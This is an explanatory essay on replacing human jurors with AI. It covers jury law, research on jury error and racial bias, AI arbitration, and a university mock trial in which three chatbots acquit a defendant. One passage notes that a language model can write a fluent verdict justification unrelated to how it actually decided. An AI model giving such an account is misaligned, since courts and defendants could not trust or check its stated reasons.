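# Algorithmic substitutes for human jurors: justice, legitimacy and the need for human adoption

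## What does a jury do, and how could a machine take its place?

A jury is a panel of lay people, usually twelve, who hear the evidence at a trial and decide whether a defendant is guilty or, in a civil case, liable. Some lawyers and technologists now ask whether software could do the job instead. They usually mean a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that is trained on text and writes replies to written prompts.

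The boldest proposals are for a *machine verdict*, a finding of guilt or innocence that a program produces and that is binding without a further human decision. Milder proposals are for a *machine recommendation*, a verdict that a program produces but that has no force until people with authority accept it. This acceptance is *human adoption*, and most of the philosophical problems concern it. Requiring adoption lets a prejudiced or careless jury block an outcome more just than its own, but if adoption isn't required, somebody has to explain where the program's outcome gets its authority.

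### The jury and the judge

Jury rules differ between countries. England and Wales and the United States share an outline and part company on the details.

In England and Wales, officials summon people at random from the electoral register, and a second random draw in the courtroom selects twelve jurors. Lawyers there have very little say in who sits. American courts also start from a random list, but the judge and the lawyers then question the candidates, a stage called *voir dire*. Each side can ask the judge to remove anyone who seems biased, and can strike a limited number of others without giving a reason, though not because of their race or sex. Juries usually have twelve members, but Scotland seats fifteen, and Florida uses six for all but capital crimes.

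The judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact. The judge rules on which evidence the jurors may hear, tells them what the prosecution has to prove and, if they convict, normally passes sentence. The jurors decide which witnesses to believe and whether the facts they find amount to the crime. A judge who thinks the evidence could not support a conviction can stop the case and direct an acquittal, but no judge can order a jury to convict.

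Judges also instruct jurors in how to reason. In trials for sexual offences, English judges follow a handbook under which they should warn jurors against false assumptions, such as that a real victim would report the attack at once. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Moves to Stop Rape Victims Being Judged* reports that in December 2026 the government promised to make that warning a legal duty, though a judge could still leave it out. The jurors still decide guilt. A program that replaced only the jury would therefore rely on a human judge to explain the law and select the evidence.

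The *standard of proof* is how strong the case must be for a finding. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which English judges usually explain to jurors as being "sure" of guilt. In most civil cases, "more likely than not" is enough. The higher standard makes wrongful convictions (of innocent people) rarer but wrongful acquittals (of guilty people) more common. Courts attach no official percentage to reasonable doubt, which makes the standard hard to write into a program.

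American jurors must be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime, a rule the Supreme Court extended to every state in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020). English jurors must first try to reach a unanimous verdict, but once a little over two hours have passed, the judge may allow a full jury to decide by a majority of eleven to one or ten to two. If too many jurors hold out, the jury is "hung", there is no verdict, and the prosecution may seek a retrial.

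### A verdict without reasons

At the end of a trial, one juror says "guilty" or "not guilty" to each charge. Lawyers call this a general verdict, and juries in England and America give no reasons for it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) that a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons, as long as other safeguards let the accused understand the verdict.

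The law largely shields jury deliberations from scrutiny. An English juror who reveals what the jurors said to one another commits a crime, with narrow exceptions. American jurors may talk to reporters once the trial is over, but courts seldom let the losing side use what they say to challenge the verdict. Courts make an exception when there is clear evidence that a juror relied on racial stereotypes to convict.

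Acquittals are also more final than convictions. A convicted defendant can appeal, but an American prosecutor cannot appeal against a jury's acquittal even if the judge made a plain mistake of law. An English prosecutor's main recourse is to seek a retrial for a grave offence on new and compelling evidence. Because of these rules, a jury can acquit a defendant it believes is guilty under the law, which lawyers call *jury nullification*, and nobody can hold the jurors accountable for it.

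Juries don't explain their verdicts, and this can harm the people they convict. Hodgson gives the example of *R v Jogee* (2016) in *The (electric) lamp*, an article for the *Solicitors Journal*. For three decades English courts had misapplied the law of joint enterprise, under which one person can be guilty of a crime that an associate commits. After the Supreme Court corrected the mistake, the Court of Appeal said it would quash old convictions only where the right law would have made a difference. But in most of those trials the judge had offered the jury several routes to a guilty verdict, only one of them wrong, and nobody could tell which route the jurors had taken. An English appellant can challenge what the judge told the jury, but not how the jurors reasoned.

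### Trials without a jury

Most criminal cases never reach a jury. In England, magistrates, who are mostly volunteers, handle the great majority, and in the United States most defendants plead guilty. Many other countries leave verdicts to professional judges or to panels of judges and lay people. Hodgson notes that even the English Crown Court, which tries the serious cases, can sit without a jury where there is a danger of jury tampering. So the right comparison for a machine may be a judge sitting alone, and a program could in principle do better than twelve lay people but worse than the judge.

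The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) describes English ministers' plan to drop juries where the likely sentence was under three years. They abandoned it in October 2026. The remaining changes would let judges try long fraud cases alone and stop defendants from choosing a jury trial for mid-level offences, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). The bill was still before the House of Lords in early December. Rutherford's *Jury trials are still under threat* cites government estimates that the remaining changes would move 5,500 jury trials to magistrates.

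### Four jobs for software

A program could replace the whole jury and reach a verdict from the evidence. It could sit as one member and vote beside eleven people, where a unanimity rule would give it a veto. It could recommend a verdict for a jury or a judge to adopt or reject. Or it could imitate jurors so that lawyers preparing a case can test their arguments.

Lawyers can already buy simulated jurors. The ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* describes Jurypicks, a Californian start-up that feeds survey answers into a statistical model. In a wrongful dismissal case, for example, the model estimates how far people with a higher degree, or people who own a business, lean towards either side. Lawyers can also practise their questions to jurors on a library of such cases. Another start-up, Courtroom, simulates judges as well as juries and claims more than 90% accuracy,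 according to Pulse 2.0's *Courtroom Emerges From Stealth With Pre-Seed Funding*. In *Designing Persuasion*, Yoon (2026) imagines a trial team testing three versions of an opening speech on dozens of synthetic jurors, one group of whom finds the technology in the case too complex.

A writer for the National Law Review warns lawyers not to confuse reliability with validity in jury simulations. A simulation may produce the same reaction to a case summary every time and still fail to predict what a real jury would do, because real jurors argue with each other and change their minds. On that view, the tools are good for screening ideas early but bad for forecasting verdicts.

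As far as is known, programs have acted as jurors only in experiments and mock trials, such as one at the University of North Carolina's law school with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Machine recommendations have moved beyond experiments, but in private arbitration rather than jury trials.

### The practical case for an AI jury

Hodgson, an associate at the law firm Corker Binning, sets out the case for replacing jurors with an algorithm before arguing against much of it. He starts with consistency. Channel 4's programme *The Jury: Murder Trial* restaged a real murder trial in front of two juries at once, and one found murder while the other found manslaughter. Hodgson grants that this was entertainment, but hung juries show that people in real courts also hear identical evidence and disagree. The complainant and the defendant, who may be in jail awaiting trial, then have to wait to learn whether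 there will be a retrial. An algorithm, he argues, would apply the same rules and reach the same verdict however often the trial was rerun.

A simple program gives the same answer every time it is given the same case file. LLMs usually pick their words partly at random, so their answers to the same file can differ unless the operator turns the randomness down. Changing the file's wording can also change the answer. Consistency is less useful if the program is wrong, because it will repeat the error in every similar case.

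His argument from reasons is better. An AI jury could write out a "route to verdict" with its findings on each piece of evidence, and an appeal court could check it. In the *Jogee* cases, such a document might have shown at once whether the mistaken law affected the verdicts. The benefit depends on the document accurately describing how the program reached its verdict, and an LLM can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with that process. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, adds that companies keep the workings of their systems secret, so a defendant's lawyers could not examine them on appeal.

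Another argument for AI juries is that they would save time and money. When Hodgson wrote, more than 65,000 cases were waiting for the Crown Court, and by June 2026 the figure was nearly 81,000, according to The Irish Times. An AI jury would never turn up late, fall ill or need a day off. Hodgson also concludes that it could decide about seven times faster than a human jury, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison that neurons run seven orders of magnitude slower than a modern processor. But seven orders of magnitude is a factor of ten million, and neither figure is much use for estimating the length of a trial. The average contested Crown Court trial took 19.4 hours of hearings in late 2023. Much of that time is spent listening to witnesses and lawyers, and an AI jury wouldn't make them speak faster.

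He also suggests that software might catch lying witnesses by detecting tiny facial movements or stress in the voice. This is the weakest part of his argument, because researchers have not found a facial sign that reliably reveals lying, either to people or to software.

Hodgson himself worries that a hacker might change an AI jury's decision without anyone noticing, and that biased training data could carry prejudice into the verdict. In the end he proposes letting defendants choose between a jury of their peers and an algorithm, and guesses that a company facing a very technical fraud charge might prefer the algorithm. The proposal is modest and sensible to test, but it secures only the defendant's consent, and the complainant and the public also have to live with the verdict.

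### Who decides when an "AI judge" decides?

The nearest working example of human adoption comes from the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that runs private dispute resolution. In November 2025 it opened its "AI arbitrator" to users for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must opt in. They submit their claims and evidence, and each confirms that the program has summarised its submissions correctly. The program then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the binding award. In *The AI Arbitrator*, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke therefore calls the product a supervised workflow rather than a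 robot judge.

The parties never see the program's draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed it. The association claims, based on its own early tests, that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It gives no figure for how often arbitrators change the draft, so it is unclear how much difference the human review makes. The parties also agree to this process beforehand, whereas criminal defendants do not agree to be prosecuted.

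Press accounts of AI judges need careful reading. Mystal writes that Estonia uses AI judges for small claims, a story that goes back to a *Wired* article of March 2019. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls that article misleading. It says the ministry had no such project, nor "even an ambition" for one, and was looking for ways to automate procedural steps. Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, repeats in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that the ministry was exploring robot judges, and his footnote leads to the same *Wired* article. He usefully separates tools that help a judge to decide from systems that decide alone, and he found that most, if not all, of the uses he knew of were aids.

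The role of AI in China's courts is harder to establish. Mystal reports a government claim that AI adjudicates millions of cases a year there, and cites a hologram of a judge, an average of 40 days from registration to resolution in Beijing, hearings of 37 minutes and a 98% rate of acceptance without appeal. These figures don't show who decided the cases, because a court that takes filings online, holds hearings by video and has software draft its judgments could be just as quick with a human judge signing every one. Guidance issued by China's Supreme People's Court in December 2022 allows AI to assist judges but forbids it to decide in their place. It is difficult to know from outside how closely busy judges read drafts before signing them, but the claim that Chinese programs issue binding judgments by themselves remains unproven.

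### Just outcomes, fair procedures and legitimacy

Even if a program produced binding verdicts quickly and cheaply, people could still ask whether the verdicts were just, whether the procedure was fair, and whether anyone had to obey them.

At a minimum, a trial reaches a just outcome when it convicts a guilty person or acquits an innocent one. Procedural fairness depends on how the court reached its verdict, such as whether both sides had a hearing and whether the people who weighed the evidence were impartial. A court that decided cases by tossing a coin would sometimes convict the guilty, but its trials would be unfair. Twelve careful jurors can also convict an innocent person because an honest eyewitness made a mistake. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used the criminal trial as his example of "imperfect procedural justice", where a right answer exists independently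 of the procedure but no procedure is certain to find it.

*Legitimacy* is the moral right of an institution to impose its decisions, including mistaken ones. Philosophers disagree about where this right comes from, but it has to cover mistakes because every court makes them. If a court has legitimacy, a prison governor may hold someone whom a jury wrongly convicted until an appeal succeeds, and the prisoner's friends may not break him out.

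*Perceived legitimacy* is the degree to which people believe that an institution has that right. Researchers can measure it with surveys, and it can differ from actual legitimacy. The public may trust a court whose judges secretly take bribes, or lose faith in a sound court after one notorious acquittal.

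## How often do human juries go wrong, and why?

Juries make mistakes, but it is hard to say how many because courts seldom have an independent way of finding out what happened. Researchers have tried to work around this problem by comparing juries with judges, estimating accuracy from how often the two agree, and studying convicted people who later turned out to be innocent.

Most people call a verdict correct if it matches what the defendant did. Lawyers may instead call it correct if the jurors properly applied the standard of proof to the evidence they heard. A jury that acquits a burglar because the prosecution had almost no evidence is wrong in the first sense but right in the second. A program given the same misleading evidence as a jury can make the same mistake, however good its reasoning.

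### Comparing juries with judges

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago carried out the first large study, *The American Jury* (1966). They asked judges presiding over jury trials how they would have decided each case alone. For criminal trials, 555 judges reported on 3,576 cases from the 1950s.

In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The judges recorded their own verdicts before the jury returned, and the jurors also filled in questionnaires, unlike in the earlier study. The researchers had verdicts from both judge and jury in 290 trials, and the jury hung in another 28. They split the hung juries evenly between convictions and acquittals, as Kalven and Zeisel had done.

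| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both would convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both would acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the older cases and 75% of the newer ones, a small change given that juries had become far more representative in between. But agreement varied widely by location, from 89% in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. This doesn't mean that Bronx juries are worse, because if they have a reputation for acquitting, lawyers will take that into account when they bargain over pleas, and a different mix of cases will reach trial.

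Disagreement with a judge doesn't prove that a jury erred, because the judge may be wrong. The judge may know things the jurors never heard. The judge's verdict in these studies was also hypothetical, whereas the jury's could send someone to prison.

Kalven and Zeisel thought judges and juries mostly disagreed because they weighed the evidence differently, because jurors demanded stronger proof, and because jurors had feelings about the defendant or the law. They did not think jurors had misunderstood the evidence, and their results from civil trials support this. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, and the rate was the same for easy and difficult cases. If jurors had misunderstood the evidence in difficult cases, agreement should have been lower in those cases, unless the judges had misunderstood it too.

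The newer data also fit the idea that jurors want stronger proof than judges do. Eisenberg and colleagues had judges rate the evidence from 1 (weak) to 7 (strong). When a judge rated it 4, about half of juries convicted, while 65% of judges would have. At 5, nearly 80% of juries convicted and over 90% of judges would have. By contrast, when a 1971 experiment asked people to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", judges said 89% and jurors only 79%, and the jurors gave almost the same number for the much lower civil standard. But only 25 jurors took part, and the number people give on a questionnaire may differ from the standard they apply when deciding whether to convict someone.

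Kalven and Zeisel also attributed disagreement between judges and juries to jurors feeling "liberated" from the letter of the law when the evidence is close, and letting their own values decide (Farrell and Givelber, 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*). Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what justice requires rather than about what happened. A program that agreed with judges in 95% of cases would have been shown to resemble judges, but not to be more accurate than juries.

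### From agreement to accuracy

The statistician Bruce Spencer found a way to use these data without assuming that the judge is right. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, starts from the fact that judge and jury agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that each is right with probability *p* and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that they agree is then

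*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the 2000–2001 trials that did not end in a hung jury. Setting the formula equal to 0.77 gives a *p* of about 0.87, so the juries were right about 87% of the time and wrong in roughly one case in eight. The same calculation for the 1950s trials gives an accuracy of 89%. The equation has a second solution, at about 0.13, because a judge and jury who were both nearly always wrong would also agree often. Spencer uses the higher solution and accepts that it may overstate the jury's accuracy.

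The 87% estimate of jury accuracy is more likely to be too high than too low. Judge and jury listen to the same witnesses, so a good liar can fool both, and the formula then treats their shared mistake as evidence of accuracy. Judges may also be more accurate than juries, and if they are right 10 percentage points more often, the estimate for juries falls to 82%. The 77% agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because both judges and juries convict most defendants. Two people who convicted at those rates without looking at the evidence would agree 62% of the time.

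Spencer then built a more detailed model to separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals. It treats the defendant's true status as unknown and infers it from the pattern of verdicts together with how strong the judge and the jurors thought the evidence was. In one version of the model, out of every 100 defendants:

- 72 are guilty, and the jury wrongly acquits about 10 of them.
- 28 are not guilty, and the jury wrongly convicts about 7 of them.

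So about one convicted defendant in ten would be innocent. In the same version, judges are right 88% of the time and juries 83%, because judges hardly ever acquit the guilty. But judges would convict 37% of the defendants who are not guilty, compared with 25% for juries. If these figures are right, replacing juries with judges would make verdicts more accurate overall but convict more innocent people.

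These estimates may be wrong. The sample is small, and the four courts were not chosen to represent the country. The model can also mistake a guilty defendant for an innocent one if the evidence was so weak that judge and jury both acquitted. The result depends heavily on the choice of model, too. One that Spencer tried but found unsatisfactory estimated that juries convict 6% of innocent defendants, instead of 25%. Jury error is probably common enough to worry about, but none of these percentages is reliable enough to quote as the error rate of juries.

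### Counting exonerations

An exoneration is an official decision to clear a convicted person, usually after new evidence turns up. Exonerations provide strong independent evidence that a verdict was wrong, which the judge-jury studies lack. But lawyers and campaigners examine some convictions more closely than others. DNA tests mostly help where an attacker left blood or semen, as in many rapes and some murders. Someone wrongly convicted over a bar fight may finish the sentence before anyone looks into the case. Exonerations also cannot show how many wrongful acquittals there are, because nobody is looking for them.

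Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied death sentences in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* because lawyers examine those cases more closely than any others. Of the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated by the end of that period. However, many of the others had their sentences reduced, usually to life in prison, after which far fewer people work on their cases. Using a method that medical statisticians apply to patients who drop out of clinical trials, the researchers estimated that at least 4.1% would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution.

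That figure is probably the best available for any group of convictions, but it can't be assumed to hold for burglary or fraud. It is also weak evidence of how well the jurors reasoned. Wrongful convictions often begin with a mistaken eyewitness, a false confession, a lying informant or evidence that the police withheld. Even a careful jury or program might convict in such cases.

### Race and the luck of the draw

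Black defendants could be convicted more often than white ones because jurors are prejudiced or because the cases against the two groups differ. Comparing all-white juries with mixed juries doesn't settle which explanation is right, since lawyers choose jurors with the particular defendant in mind.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, solved this problem by looking at the jury pool, the people called to the courtroom before the lawyers remove any of them. They studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. The pools had about 27 people each, very few of them Black, and in roughly 40% of trials the pool had no Black members. Which pool a defendant got depended on who happened to be called that day, and the economists checked that pools with and without Black members faced similar defendants and charges. Because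 the pools differed by chance, it is reasonable to think that this difference caused the difference in verdicts.

When the jury pool had no Black members, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white ones. When it included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared, with juries convicting 71% of Black defendants and 73% of white ones. We cannot tell from the study which verdicts were correct. Juries from pools with no Black members may have convicted too many Black defendants, too few white defendants, or both. Either way, a defendant's chance of conviction should not depend on who happens to be in the jury pool.

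The same economists later studied Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (2021). They had no record of the jurors' race, so they used the neighbourhoods where about 300,000 potential jurors lived. Some neighbourhoods supplied as little as 30% of the jurors expected from their population, and many supplied over 200%. The over-represented neighbourhoods were richer and whiter. The court assigned pools of about 65 people to trials at random. The economists again tested this, running 168 comparisons between the pools and the cases, and found 5 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 8.

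They then looked at 734 trials in which the defendant could get a life sentence. Black defendants received longer sentences, and were more likely to get life, when more of the pool came from the over-represented neighbourhoods. The economists estimate that equal representation would cut the median sentence for Black defendants from 31.5 years to 16. They call this an upper bound, partly because they used population figures from 2000, which overstate the problem in fast-growing suburbs. Texas also lets juries choose the sentence, and the economists counted an acquittal as a sentence of zero years, so the estimate reflects decisions about both guilt and punishment. In most places, a machine that replaced the jury would decide only guilt.

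Studies have found similar effects with other jurors and other biases. In Gothenburg, Sweden, political parties nominate the lay people who sit with a professional judge, and the court assigns them to cases at random. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson) reports that defendants with Arabic-sounding names were convicted more often when a lay judge in their case came from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. *The Effect of Owngender Juries on Conviction Rates* (Hoekstra and Street) reports that defendants on drug charges in two Florida counties were convicted less often when more of the jurors shared their gender. The study found no such effect for other charges, which is a reason to be careful with the result.

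Some good studies have found no racial bias. *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?* (Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong, 2025) examined grand juries, the panels that decide whether to charge a suspect. The jurors saw the defendants' names, some of which were distinctively Black, but not the defendants themselves. Three tests found no discrimination, and two more suggested that racial bias explained at most 0.3% of the gap in felony convictions between Black and white people. But a name is a weaker cue than seeing the defendant throughout a trial, and a grand jury needs much less evidence to charge than a trial jury needs to convict.

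English juries may also differ from American ones in racial bias. *Are Juries Fair?* (Thomas, 2010), a study for the Ministry of Justice, examined more than 68,000 jury verdicts and found that juries convicted 63% of white and Asian defendants and 67% of Black defendants. Thomas also showed groups of real jurors the same simulated trial with defendants of different races, and the defendant's race made no significant difference to their verdicts. This may be partly because English lawyers have so little control over who sits on the jury. The evidence for racial bias is strong for particular American courts, but it does not show that juries everywhere are biased.

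### When a juror's racism comes to light

Statistics like these rarely help an individual defendant, who has to show that something went wrong in his own trial. That is difficult because courts seldom accept jurors' testimony about their deliberations. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to admit jurors' testimony that other jurors had been drinking and taking drugs during the trial.

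The exception for racism comes from *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). A Colorado jury had convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of harassing and groping two teenage sisters. Two jurors then told his lawyer that a third, a former police officer, had argued that Peña-Rodriguez must be guilty because Mexican men believe they can do what they like with women. The same juror had dismissed an alibi witness as an illegal immigrant, although the witness had testified that he was in the country legally. The Colorado courts refused to consider this evidence. The Supreme Court ruled, five to three, that a trial judge must be able to consider such evidence when a juror clearly stated that he or she relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict.

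The exception applies only when a juror's statement tends to show that race was a significant reason for the juror's vote, so an offhand racist remark is not enough. The justices left lower courts to decide how much proof a defendant needs to get a new trial. The biggest limit is that somebody in the jury room has to report what was said, so the exception does not cover a prejudiced juror who keeps quiet about his reasons. The ruling also does nothing about biased acquittals, which come up later with the blocking argument.

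### What happens in the jury room

Jurors often misunderstand the law. In the same English research, Thomas had 797 jurors watch a judge give legal directions in a simulated trial. Only 31% fully understood the directions in the terms the judge had used, although most jurors at two of the three courts said they were easy to follow. ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* cites research by Shari Seidman Diamond, a psychologist and lawyer, in which jurors failed to understand their instructions in 17% of cases. The two percentages measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly. A juror can misunderstand a definition without it affecting the verdict, and another juror may be able to explain it.

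Diamond and her colleagues filmed 50 real civil juries in Arizona as they deliberated. The jurors took the instructions seriously, but they also filled gaps in them from their own experience. In most cases, for instance, they talked about whether the parties had insurance, which they were not supposed to consider. Simply telling jurors to ignore something they think is relevant doesn't work very well.

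Deliberation can fix some of these mistakes. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), in *Inside the Jury*, showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of twelve. The average juror remembered about 60% of the facts, but the jury collectively remembered about 90%. That only helps if the jurors who remember a fact speak up and the others listen. Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, found that mock jurors were good at correcting each other's mistakes about the evidence but not about the law. This makes sense, because jurors who saw the same witness can compare memories, but they can't correct each other about the judge's instructions if none of them understood those instructions.

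Critics of deliberation point out that it seldom changes the result. Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct the first vote, and found that the side with the majority on that vote won in about nine juries out of ten. We can't tell from the vote counts why jurors in the minority changed their votes. Some surely gave in to pressure, but all the jurors had heard the same evidence, so the majority may also have had the better case and been able to explain why.

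Talking can also make a group more extreme than its members were. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, gave civil cases to about 3,000 people in more than 500 mock juries. Each person first decided alone how much a company should pay as a punishment, and then the group had to agree on an amount. In 27% of the groups, the final award equalled or exceeded the highest figure any member had chosen alone. Jurors who leaned towards a light punishment, by contrast, tended to become more lenient after talking. A choice between guilty and not guilty leaves less room for this drift than an award of money, which has no natural limit.

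Jurors also do not have an equal say. *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins, 1957) found that in mock juries from the 1950s, three of the twelve people usually did at least half of the talking, and that men and people with better jobs spoke more. Race may still affect who gets heard. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2024) found that more diverse juries changed jurors' private opinions but hardly changed the group's verdicts, because white jurors who disagreed with the group had more influence than jurors of colour who did. This account comes from *Minds, Not Votes*, an online replication that reproduced the main results but cast doubt on one of the finer distinctions, so the finding is best treated as tentative.

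Racial diversity seems to improve jury discussion. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) compared six-person mock juries that were either all white or had four white and two Black members. Both groups watched a summary of a Black man's trial for sexual assault. The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes, compared with 38 for the all-white juries, and mentioned more of the facts (about 30, compared with 26). They also made fewer factual errors, about 4 per jury instead of 7, and left fewer uncorrected. Black jurors did not account for all of the improvement, since white jurors were more accurate on mixed juries than on all-white ones. Many of them were already less inclined to convict before deliberating, so the prospect of discussing the case in a mixed group may have made them more careful.

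In *Democracy, judgment, and juries*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg doubts that jurors should deliberate under the current rules. Courts exclude jurors who know anything about the case and expect the rest to judge only what they hear at the trial. If the trial supplies everything a juror needs, discussion adds little and risks spreading one juror's error to the others. She thinks jurors under these rules should vote separately and let the majority decide. Deliberation makes more sense to her if jurors may bring local knowledge. Someone from the Bronx, for example, may have a better idea than someone from Albany of whether a police officer had reason to feel threatened on a Bronx street.

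Her argument assumes that jurors take in the information presented at trial. The mock juries suggest that jurors miss much of it, and that other jurors can help them recover some of what they missed. This is a reason to keep deliberation even for jurors with no outside knowledge.

### Better juries

Courts can reduce many of these failings while keeping human jurors. Anyone who wants to replace juries with software should therefore compare the software with both today's average jury and a jury working under good conditions.

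Giving jurors a written summary of the judge's directions is an inexpensive way to improve their understanding. When Thomas did this, the share of jurors who fully understood the directions rose from 31% to 48%, though more than half still did not. Plainer language also helps. In *Improving Decisions on Death by Revising and Testing Jury Instructions*, Diamond and Levi (1996) rewrote the instructions that Illinois gave to jurors deciding on a death sentence, and mock jurors understood the new version better.

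The benefits of note-taking are less clear. In *Juror Notetaking and Question Asking During Trials*, Heuer and Penrod (1994) ran an experiment in 160 real trials across 33 American states, randomly determining whether jurors could take notes or question witnesses. Some judges had feared that taking notes would distract jurors. It did not, but it did little to improve their memory. Being able to ask questions helped jurors feel that they understood the evidence. Both reforms are harmless and worth having, but neither is likely to prevent many wrongful convictions.

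Changing who sits on the jury could have larger effects. In Harris County, Anwar and colleagues found that most of the imbalance was in the jury pool before lawyers removed anyone. They cite a newspaper report that fewer than a third of people summoned turned up and that a fifth of the letters came back undelivered. Courts could update their addresses more often and add people from tax or benefit records to the lists of voters and drivers. They could also send extra summonses to the neighbourhoods that supply too few jurors. A handful of American courts already do this, at fairly low cost. However, the large reduction in sentences that the economists predict comes from a simulation, which assumes that the extra jurors would behave like those who already turn up from the same neighbourhoods.

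American courts could also stop lawyers from removing jurors without giving a reason, a power known as the peremptory challenge. The Supreme Court banned racially motivated challenges in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), but the ban is easy to evade because a lawyer can usually think of some other explanation. *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona* notes that objections under *Batson* rarely succeed. In January 2022 Arizona became the first state to abolish peremptory challenges. To remove a juror there, a lawyer now has to show that the juror probably can't be fair.

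Researchers who compared juries in Maricopa County in 2019 and 2022 found more people of colour serving after Arizona banned peremptory challenges, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries*. The court also needed to call fewer people for each trial. A comparison of two years on either side of the pandemic can't prove that the ban was responsible, and a more representative jury is not necessarily more accurate. When Fradella, Spohn and colleagues surveyed 195 people who work in the state's courts, judges liked the ban mainly because it saved time, while trial lawyers complained that they had lost control over jury selection and that trials had become less fair.

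## How have AI systems done when asked to judge as jurors?

Some tests of AI jurors measure whether a program can predict what human jurors would say, and others measure whether it reaches the right verdict. A program that predicted jurors perfectly would be very useful to a trial lawyer, but it would also reproduce the jurors' faults. It would repeat the verdicts they reach by misunderstanding the judge's directions, and it would convict Black defendants too readily where local jurors do. Anyone who wants to replace juries because they make mistakes needs a program that reaches a different verdict in the cases juries get wrong.

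Nearly all the research tests how well AI systems predict people's verdicts, because this is much easier to study than whether the systems' own verdicts are correct. Researchers can show the same case to people and to a program and compare the answers. Accuracy is as hard to measure for a program as for a jury. Researchers could test it using a mix of convictions that DNA evidence later overturned and convictions that it confirmed, so that a program could not score well by always acquitting. But an LLM might have learned from news stories in its training data which defendants were innocent. As far as is known, nobody has published such a test of AI jurors.

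### A mock trial in North Carolina

UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to have AI systems return a verdict. On 24 October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok sat as the jury in a mock robbery trial at the University of North Carolina. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, designed the trial and played the judge. He set it in 2036, under an imaginary law that allows AI juries, and took the facts from a case he had defended in the school's Juvenile Justice Clinic.

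The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old at a school where one student in ten was Black. Another Black student had demanded money from Victor Fehler, a white 15-year-old, while Justus stood nearby. The prosecution did not claim that Justus had spoken to Fehler or touched him, so it had to prove that Justus shared the other student's intent, or that he helped or encouraged him. Fehler testified that Justus had stood behind him with a menacing stare, and that he could have tried to run if Justus had not been there. The prosecutor said that Justus was nearly twice Fehler's size and had smiled while boxing him in. Justus testified that he never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about the robbery.

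Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and the models received a real-time transcript. The models then exchanged arguments over several rounds. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal from the start, arguing that being present and reacting ambiguously under stress does not prove shared intent. Grok described itself as "torn". All three eventually settled on not guilty, and ChatGPT described the evidence about Justus's intent as ambiguous in its final statement.

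Kennedy then revealed that the judge in the real case had convicted quickly and that the North Carolina Court of Appeals had upheld the decision. Kennedy thought that if real courts tried the case repeatedly, they would return a number of guilty verdicts.

The mock trial can't show that the judge relied on a racial assumption and the AI jury did not, because nobody has independent proof of what the real boy intended. The judge also heard the real witnesses, while the models read the words of students acting out a version written by the lawyer who had lost the case. The comparison is with a single judge rather than a jury. The appeal adds little, because appeal courts generally ask whether the evidence could support a finding of guilt, not whether they would have made the same finding. The three models deliberated only once, on one close case, and began with three different positions, so a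 second run might have ended differently. The law school's account doesn't say which versions of the models took part, which makes the trial hard to repeat.

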